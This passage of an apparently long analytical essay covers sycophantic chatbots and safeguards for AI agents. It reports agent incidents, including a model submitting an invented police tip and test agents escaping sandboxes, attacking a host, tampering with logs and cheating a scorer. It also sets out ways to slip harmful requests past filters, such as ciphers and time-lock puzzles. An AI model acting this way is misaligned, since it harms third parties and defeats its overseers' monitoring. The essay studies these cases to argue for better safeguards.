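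Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the drug that was keeping her alive. If so, the schedule itself was dangerous, and a filter could in principle have caught it. In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder says that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A filter might have caught the encouragement, but replies that strengthen a delusion are harder to catch because early ones can sound merely supportive.

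A lawsuit concerns one person, and nobody can observe how that person would have fared without the chatbot. Researchers have to compare groups to find out how chatbots affect people in general.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often models flatter users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. These models are now old, so the figure may not describe current ones.

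The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a 25% increase. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the flattery caused the difference. But they measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, and some may have apologised anyway.

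People preferred the version that had this effect. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have made the same mistake as OpenAI.

### Trials that lasted several weeks

Four randomised trials have followed people for longer: *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025).

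| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or one of two voices; free, personal or impersonal topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | How friendly the chatbot was; emotional or political topics; memory or none |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks, 12 conversations | A flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
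| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 21 days | A companion chatbot or word games |

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. The team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might chat more and be lonelier by the fourth without the chatbot having caused either.

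The conditions that the researchers assigned had tiny effects. People who used voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything. These comparisons are slightly uncertain because the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the assigned version. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the trial, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain those changes.

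Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's friendliness more precisely. They added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activations of the model Llama-3.1-70B. At full positive strength, the model joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at full negative strength it was cold and formal. In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, so a company that tested only first conversations would have overestimated the friendly versions' lasting advantage almost threefold.

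Attachment, by contrast, increased. People's sadness at ending their conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendly versions, even as people felt less understood. Moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, and the median model released in 2025 was not far from that level. The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For friendly chatbots that also discussed emotional topics, they estimate one for every 11.

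None of this measurably worsened people's health. Friendliness changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so even a small average effect over four weeks is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed political ones. This may be because the political discussions helped, since people who had emotional conversations for a month did about as well as a separate group who had only one conversation.

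In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They also became nearly as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as before, and three of the four main outcomes, including how well they felt other people understood them, showed no clear change. The conversations covered topics where flattery could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. The trial is evidence that flattery slightly changed how people saw their relationships, but much weaker evidence that it harmed those relationships. When the team let 500 other people try all three chatbot styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

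There is also some evidence against the idea that chatbots are habit-forming. Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their daily task. Only 14 of the 65 people assigned to use a chatbot had, compared with 40 of the 65 assigned to play word games. This suggests that most people can easily give up a chatbot they were told to use, but it is weaker evidence about people who sought one out because they were lonely.

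Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries who chose their own chatbot use. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and this use seemed to make them lonelier later. Knowing which came first helps establish cause, but a third factor, such as an illness that keeps someone at home all year, could still explain both.

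Whether a chatbot seems to help with loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. Fortune describes an experiment in which first-year students texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The same review cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did. A chatbot may therefore relieve loneliness less than texting a new friend does, but more than spending the time alone.

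These trials can't rule out rare, severe harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,028 people would have an 82% chance of including no such user, but 50,000 of the chatbot's 500 million users would be harmed. Chatbots could therefore have small effects on most people, as measured in the trials, and terrible effects on a few, as alleged in the lawsuits.

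### Patterns in 1.5 million conversations

To find rare cases, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

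Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. But "potential" doesn't mean that harm occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted.

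The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations where they had adopted a false belief, and less often than usual where they had sent a message they regretted. This makes sense, because people can only complain about harm they have noticed. A company that used ratings to look for harm would find some of the regretted messages, but the false beliefs would look like successes.

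Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next, partly to protect privacy. They missed cases where a user acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again, so the true rates are probably higher. The classifiers also make mistakes, and nobody knows what these users would have believed without Claude. Someone who already thinks the neighbours are spying on them may well become more convinced of it anyway.

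### Replies that are kind and true

A woman might tell a chatbot every evening about arguments with her sister. It might answer, "That sounds exhausting. It makes sense that you wanted a quiet night." Both sentences are kind and probably true. After three months, she might have stopped calling her sister because the chatbot is easier to talk to. Another woman might get exactly the same replies, feel calmer and call her sister the next morning.

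A filter can't tell the two women apart if their conversations are identical. A model that reads all three months of messages has a better chance, since the first woman might mention that she no longer calls. But she might not, and the chatbot has no access to most of a person's life, whereas an agent's tool calls leave a record.

Text-based checks are still useful for the more extreme cases. When a user claims to be a prophet and the chatbot emphatically agrees, the problem is visible in the text, and a company can train the model to answer differently. OpenAI has done some of this. According to The Decoder, the share of replies that followed its guidelines on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97% with an update to GPT-5. But that figure doesn't measure whether users became less dependent. Someone could still talk to no one but the model, even if it followed every guideline.

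### Measuring what happens to users

A consequence-based safeguard would check on the users themselves, for instance with a short monthly questionnaire about loneliness. This works badly for a single person. If the woman's score gets worse, the cause could be the chatbot, the argument with her sister or the winter, and nobody can observe how she would have felt over those months without a chatbot. By the time a slow trend stands out from her ordinary ups and downs, most of the harm may have happened.

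It works much better for a whole version of a model. A company can give the new version to one random group of users and keep another group on the old one, then compare them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, at the usual 5% significance level. For the effect of flattery on social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (d = 0.20), that is about 390 people per group. For the effect of emotional topics on emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues (d = 0.06), it is about 4,400. ChatGPT could find that many volunteers in a few minutes.

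Time is the harder constraint. OpenAI monitored the April update for two days before it acted, which was long enough to notice flattery but too short to detect loneliness. A company that releases a new version every few weeks may not want to delay each one for an eight-week trial. It could release the update to most users during the trial and withdraw it if the results were bad, but many people would already have been exposed. The people worst affected might also stop answering questionnaires. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 16% of those assigned a chatbot did not complete all 12 conversations.

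Measuring these harms also puts privacy at risk, because people would not want an employer or an insurer to see a monthly record of how lonely or depressed they feel. A trial needs such records from only a few thousand volunteers, whereas monitoring would need them from every user. This is a good reason to test versions of a model rather than score individuals.

The provider could more easily count hours of use, which it already records, but hours are a poor guide to harm. Someone who is housebound may chat for three hours a day and be better off for it, and a limit on hours would cut them off along with someone whose delusions are getting worse. The provider's incentives are also mixed, because time spent is a common measure of commercial success. When OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, it said that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked (eWeek's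 *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*).

### Reminders every three hours

Two American states require AI companions to display reminders during long conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and that reminder must also suggest a break. For adults, California requires a notice only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human.

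Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The three-hour reminder is set well above the use that researchers have studied. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew with at most ten minutes of use each weekday. None of these people would normally have reached the reminder, and neither would someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night, or 60 hours a month. The rule may still reach the people in most danger if they are the ones who chat until morning.

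Most people also know they are talking to an AI without the notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed a policy question with a chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 98% still knew that they had been talking to an AI. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence, perhaps because they hadn't known that. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read the same advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. The label did not significantly change the effect of flattery.

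Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot could even deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. A lonely person who has turned to a chatbot for comfort may not benefit from hearing that it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. According to WUWM, the two researchers also suggest that people may confide more when they remember that the listener isn't human, although a chatbot, unlike a doctor or lawyer, has no duty of confidentiality.

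The paper argues this without evidence from a trial, and acknowledges that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. Kirk and colleagues provide a little indirect support. At the end of their study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A blunt notice in the middle of a painful conversation could have a similar effect. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning users different wordings and intervals, and legislators could then replace the three-hour rule with whatever worked.

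### A ban defined partly by its effect

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

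On paper, this rule suits slow harms much better than a timer does. It applies however long a conversation lasts, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time and states that a company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" gives companies a defence. OpenAI could say that it never meant GPT-4o to flatter anyone, and that flattery was a side effect of training on user ratings. A regulator could reply that OpenAI chose to reward approval and had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the launch, and it isn't obvious who would win.

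The effect is also hard to prove. To show that someone made a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", a regulator needs to know what that person would have done without the chatbot. A randomised trial can make this comparison for a group, but not for an individual. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to apologise, but one missing apology is too minor to count as significant harm. Since the Act also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", a larger and longer trial might be enough, even if it could not identify which users were harmed.

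Outside researchers can run such trials, but they usually have to build their own version of a chatbot and pay people to use it. The companies have the real product and users who chose it, and they already compare versions before a launch. A regulator could require companies to continue some of those comparisons for a few months and to ask users about loneliness, sleep and time with friends, as well as whether they liked the answers.

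## Single actions that cannot be undone

A company has weeks to notice that a chatbot is making people lonelier, but an agent that sends a form to the wrong website may do all of the harm within a second. A chatbot that gives someone weapons instructions may do harm just as quickly, but the text of those instructions is itself dangerous. A form can do harm even if its wording is ordinary. Two sets of incidents from 2026 show how long it can take to discover such an action.

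### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Its job in an automated test was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description, and left the name and contact fields empty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

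Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October (ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026)). The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had been in the website's records, but the police found it only after Anthropic told them (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026)). The site had marked it as spam, so it never reached detectives. Officials haven't explained why the site did this, and Anthropic couldn't have counted on it.

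Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip as one of four kinds of unintended action. In the others, Claude ran commands on outside servers, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", working around an obstacle instead of stopping.

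Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing past transcripts, a method that can easily miss some, as an earlier search showed. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. In August, while preparing material for outside investigators, staff found transcripts that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

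### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second set of incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate. Many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigators spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and published a report on 26 August. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Greenblatt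 (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

OpenAI dates the incident from 7 to 13 July, so the agents had about a week. The METR report came out 44 days after that week ended. The investigators' records were unreliable because the agents had tried to tamper with logs and 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, which makes it harder to establish what happened by reading them.

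Hugging Face can repair its systems and change its passwords, but it can't take back anything the agents learned while they were inside.

### Why caps and counts come too late

The runaway accounting agent spent about $14 a second, so stopping it in half the time would have halved the bill. In general, a harm that grows at a rate r reaches r × T if someone stops it after T seconds. But a single action that does harm H does that much harm however quickly someone notices. Noticing early can still limit the consequences, for example by keeping detectives from following a false lead for a week, but it can't prevent the action.

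A spending cap wouldn't have stopped the police tip either. The message was about 36 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, which cost a twentieth of a cent at $10 per million tokens. A $200 budget would cover 400,000 such tips. A rate limit of one form a day would also have allowed it.

An operator could limit the number of actions instead of the amount of money. But as with weapons instructions, a limit above zero makes sense only if some loss is tolerable. If even one action would be unacceptable, the operator has to ban it. Someone then has to decide in advance which actions to ban, and whoever wrote the instructions for the Philadelphia test evidently did not anticipate tip forms.

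Anthropic also couldn't measure the effect, because a monitor on its computers could record that a form had gone out but not what the police did with it. The police could read the tip but not the run that produced it, and a real witness might have written the same words. The evidence that the tip was false was in the transcript, which showed a model inventing tasks for random pages. A trajectory judge might well have caught it, but only if it had reached a verdict before the model sent the form.

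The Hugging Face break-in differed in that there were many messages to count beforehand. If all 70,000 fell within the week, the agents sent about 10,000 a day, or about eight per agent, which no ordinary rate limit would stop. But these agents were supposed to be isolated and should have sent each other no messages, so a monitor that could see the channel could have raised an alarm at the first one.

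### Cutting off the network

In the October report, Anthropic said it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Bot Mutiny adds that the company moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested against them, though that is little evidence that they would block the next unexpected action.

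Keeping test agents off the live web is the surest of the remaining safeguards, but it has drawbacks. A search for obscure information is hard to imitate without the real web, according to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). AI companies therefore normally run such tests on the live internet, and a company that tests without it can't compare its results with theirs. Anthropic also repeats each task hundreds or thousands of times, which exposes rare misbehaviour. If customers' agents still use the live web but test agents don't, some of that misbehaviour may first appear with customers.

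The block also has to work. In the four cybersecurity cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. This is arguably worse than a connection the model knows about, since a model that believes nothing is real has less reason to be careful. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

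Some testers deliberately leave agents connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in hacking tests from 25 to 28 July, with the developers' cyber filters turned off. In 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, including against real people. These actions failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. In the worst case, an agent spent more than a day trying to get malicious code into a public software project, and someone warned publicly that the code was malware. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, was surprised that the institute had used no network sandbox.

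A less drastic option is to let agents read web pages but not submit anything. Browsers normally use one type of request to fetch a page and another to send a form, so a gateway can block the second type. Blocking form submissions would probably have stopped the police tip, whereas a list of permitted destinations would be of little use in a test on randomly chosen pages. But the block would also prevent the agent from logging in or using many search forms, and some badly designed sites change their records when a visitor opens a link.

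### Rehearsing in a copy

An operator can also run the agent in a copy of the environment first. The invoice agent from the first section could work on a copy of the accounts with an imitation bank. A program would then compare the accounts before and after the run. If the agent had paid €4,000 to a supplier who is owed €40, the office manager would see the error before any real money was sent.

If the manager approves, the program should carry out the recorded actions instead of running the agent again. A language model does the same task slightly differently each time, so a second run might do something that didn't happen in the rehearsal. Before replaying the actions, the program also has to check that the relevant records in the real accounts haven't changed. If a colleague has just paid the invoice by hand, replaying the agent's payment will pay it twice.

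Operators can easily copy their own files and databases, though the copies take up storage and may duplicate confidential data. Outside services are harder to copy. An imitation bank can confirm the amount of a payment but can't reveal that the real account belongs to a thief. To avoid building each imitation by hand, operators can have a language model simulate the tools, as Ruan, Dong and colleagues did in 2023 with a system called ToolEmu. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the agent failures it identified could really happen. The rest would have been false alarms for anyone relying on the rehearsal.

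The agent must also be unable to leave the copy. According to Park, one of Anthropic's models couldn't open a practice form and went to the real one instead.

### Holding an action back

Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. An operator could delay an agent's emails, form submissions and payments in the same way. This helps only if a person or program finds the mistake before the delay ends.

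Suppose a monitor takes m minutes on average to notice a bad action, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones rare. A delay of D minutes then gives the monitor a chance of

1 − e^(−D/m)

of noticing in time. If m is ten minutes, a 30-second delay catches about 5% of bad actions and a 30-minute delay catches 95%. But if the average were the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the police tip, holding every form for a whole day would catch only 1.4%. Without a check that looks at waiting actions, a delay mostly just slows the agent down.

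Holding actions before they take effect can slow the agent a lot. If a job involves eight emails and the agent needs the reply to each one before writing the next, a 30-minute hold on each email adds four hours. The operator can reduce the lost time by holding only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments to new suppliers, and letting the agent do other work during the hold.

### Undo logs

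An agent's operator can prepare to reverse some actions by keeping an undo log, which records each action and how to reverse it. Patil, Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley proposed this for language models in 2024 with a system called GoEX. They argued that an action is often easier to judge after seeing its result. GoEX kept earlier versions of files, used a database's own ability to cancel a group of changes, and had the model write a reversing call for web services. For actions that could not be reversed, it relied on limiting what the agent could access.

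A year later, researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM used undo in STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. If a repair makes the system worse, STRATUS reverses it before trying another. It solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests. Undo made the agents more useful because they could try repairs that would otherwise have been too risky. But undo depends on measuring the system's condition promptly and controlling everything the repair touches.

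In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described "sagas", long database jobs split into steps, each paired with a compensating step that runs if the job later fails. Compensation doesn't always restore the original situation. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the compensating step is to ask for the money back, and the supplier may refuse. If the agent changes a supplier's address and a colleague then edits the same record, restoring the old version would also erase the colleague's edit.

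Database researchers have long recognized that effects on the outside world are hard to undo. A 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues gives the example of a cash machine, which can't recover money it has already handed to a customer. The solution is to hold back any output until the steps that led to it will never need to be reversed. For an AI agent, this means letting it work freely on files and databases that can be restored, but requiring a delay or an approval before anything is sent outside the system.

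The program that runs an agent should write the undo log where the agent can't change it. An agent that can edit the log can remove the only record of what needs undoing, and the agents in the ExploitGym tests tried to tamper with logs.

### Asking a person

A person could have stopped the police tip by reading the form before it went out. Human approval can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but people tire of approving actions just as they tire of requests to raise a spending cap.

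In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Partway through sessions with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the experimenters replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while about 910 approved it. Anthropic estimates that auto mode, a classifier that decides on commands in the user's place, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison agrees that people shouldn't have to approve actions constantly, but points out that 11% would still have got through. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default on most of its plans that month. Paid testers may also be less careful with a test project than with their own files.

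Combining human review with the classifier might not help much. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, 0.11 × 0.864, or about 9.5%, of dangerous commands would pass both, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. The real improvement could be smaller, because people may pay even less attention when they know a program has already checked.

It makes more sense to ask people less often. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, three of which can't be reversed. Someone who spends ten seconds on each action needs 50 minutes and will probably read few of them properly. Spending five minutes on each of the three irreversible actions takes only 15 minutes. But it is hard to decide which three to show. The model in the Philadelphia test already had instructions to avoid anything "destructive", and filling in a form on a public website doesn't sound destructive.

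### A classifier that blocked the cleanup

Auto mode checks a command before it runs, and an attack from August 2026 shows how this check can fail. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found a way to trick Claude Code into running a harmful program, and says it worked about 80% of the time. Willison reports that in a few runs, Claude detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the program. Auto mode, which had allowed the command that started the program, blocked the command to stop it.

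The two decisions make some sense from the commands alone. Programmers run unfamiliar code all the time, and the command that started the harmful program must have looked like a normal part of the work. Forcibly stopping a running program can destroy someone's work, which is a reason for a cautious classifier to block the command. But the danger of each command depended on what the program was doing to the computer. A monitor that measured this could have treated the stop command as a repair, although it would have detected the harm only after the program had started.

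Auto mode had looked much stronger in an earlier test. An outside company tried 720 attacks with hidden instructions against three Claude models using auto mode, and none succeeded, which suggests a success rate below about 0.4% for attacks of that kind. Rehberger's attack used no hidden instructions for the model to follow, so the earlier result didn't apply to it.

Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network connections and keeping passwords out of their reach. If something goes wrong, the operator can then delete the container or virtual machine without relying on a classifier to approve the cleanup. Data the agent has already sent out cannot be recalled, so the network restriction has to be in place from the start.

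## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Claude Code's auto mode allowed Rehberger's harmful program to start because the command did not show what the program would do. A more careful classifier could have read the program's code first, which would often help, but no classifier can work out what every program will do. In the paper that introduced mosaic prompting, Glukhov and colleagues apply this old result to language models and add a theorem about disguised answers. A later group used cryptography to prove that some harmful requests and answers can get past any filter that lacks the time to decode them.

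### Judging what a program will do

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it has a particular behaviour, such as deleting a user's files. The theorem covers any behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can always tell whether a program ever deletes files. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any calculation that doesn't touch files finishes. Someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes files. That program deletes files exactly when the calculation finishes, so checking it would show whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell this. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself finish, and then does the opposite.

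The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. In principle, a checker could run a program on a finite machine until the program stopped or the machine returned to an earlier state. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far too many to go through. The theorem also only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A filter can refuse any program it can't verify, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

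### Answers that the user can unscramble

The second theorem concerns output filters and makes three assumptions. First, the model will apply any reversible rewriting that the user asks for. Second, the filter has access only to the output and has no information about which rewritings the user can undo. Third, a forbidden text remains forbidden after rewriting if the user can undo the rewriting. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every output or none.

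Suppose the model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and the provider permits A and B but forbids C and D. A user asks the model to swap A with C and B with D before replying. If the model's real answer is C, it sends A, and the user swaps it back. A filter that receives A can't distinguish an ordinary A from a disguised C, so it has to block A. It has to block B too, because that could be a disguised D. All four answers are then blocked, and the only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing. The argument also works if D is the only forbidden answer. One user could swap D with A, another with B and a third with C, so any of the permitted answers might be a disguised D.

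In this small example, the user's list of swaps already contains the forbidden answers, so the user gains little. A cipher is more useful, because the user can decode a text without knowing in advance what it will say. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with a line from *Animal Farm* and a cipher in which the user and the model both shift each letter by three places. But the result looks like gibberish, which a filter can block.

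The user also has to tell the model which rewriting to use. A filter that reads the whole conversation, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, receives that instruction too, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The user could write the instruction as a complicated program, and Rice's theorem would then apply again. The model might make mistakes following such a program, though a model that can run code would make fewer.

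A provider could avoid the problem by allowing only answers from an approved list. That might suit an invoice agent that reports "paid" or "not paid", but it would make a chatbot useless. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem that they can manage with access controls and user monitoring, but that a better classifier can't solve.

### Time-lock puzzles

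Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, found a way to hide a harmful request in text that doesn't look like gibberish. Their method uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. Anyone can open the puzzle, but only after a set amount of computing. Using more computers doesn't make this faster, because each step needs the result of the one before.

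To make a puzzle, someone chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver gets n, r and t, but not p and q. Starting with r, the solver has to square the number, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The maker knows p and q and can use a shortcut. Dividing 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves a much smaller remainder e, and r^e mod n gives the same solution.

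With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, n is 77. The solver squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but if n had 2,048 bits and t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings and the maker roughly 4,000 multiplications.

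Nobody has proved that solvers can't find a shortcut of their own. Anyone who can split n into p and q can use the maker's shortcut. The puzzle therefore depends on that split being hard, as does RSA, a widely used encryption method. The assumption that it is hard looks less safe than it did when the paper came out. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the methods affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and who advised people to assume that anything using RSA is affected.

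Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which they hope even quantum computers can't solve. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic algorithm that could in theory solve some of the newer quantum-resistant problems, so lattices may not be a completely safe replacement. The 2025 paper proves its result only for the RSA-type puzzle and leaves the extension to other puzzles for future work. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), describes the main step of that extension as easy.

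### A request hidden in the choice of words

Theorem 1 states that for any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there is a model, M′, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than M′ can distinguish from the innocent ones.

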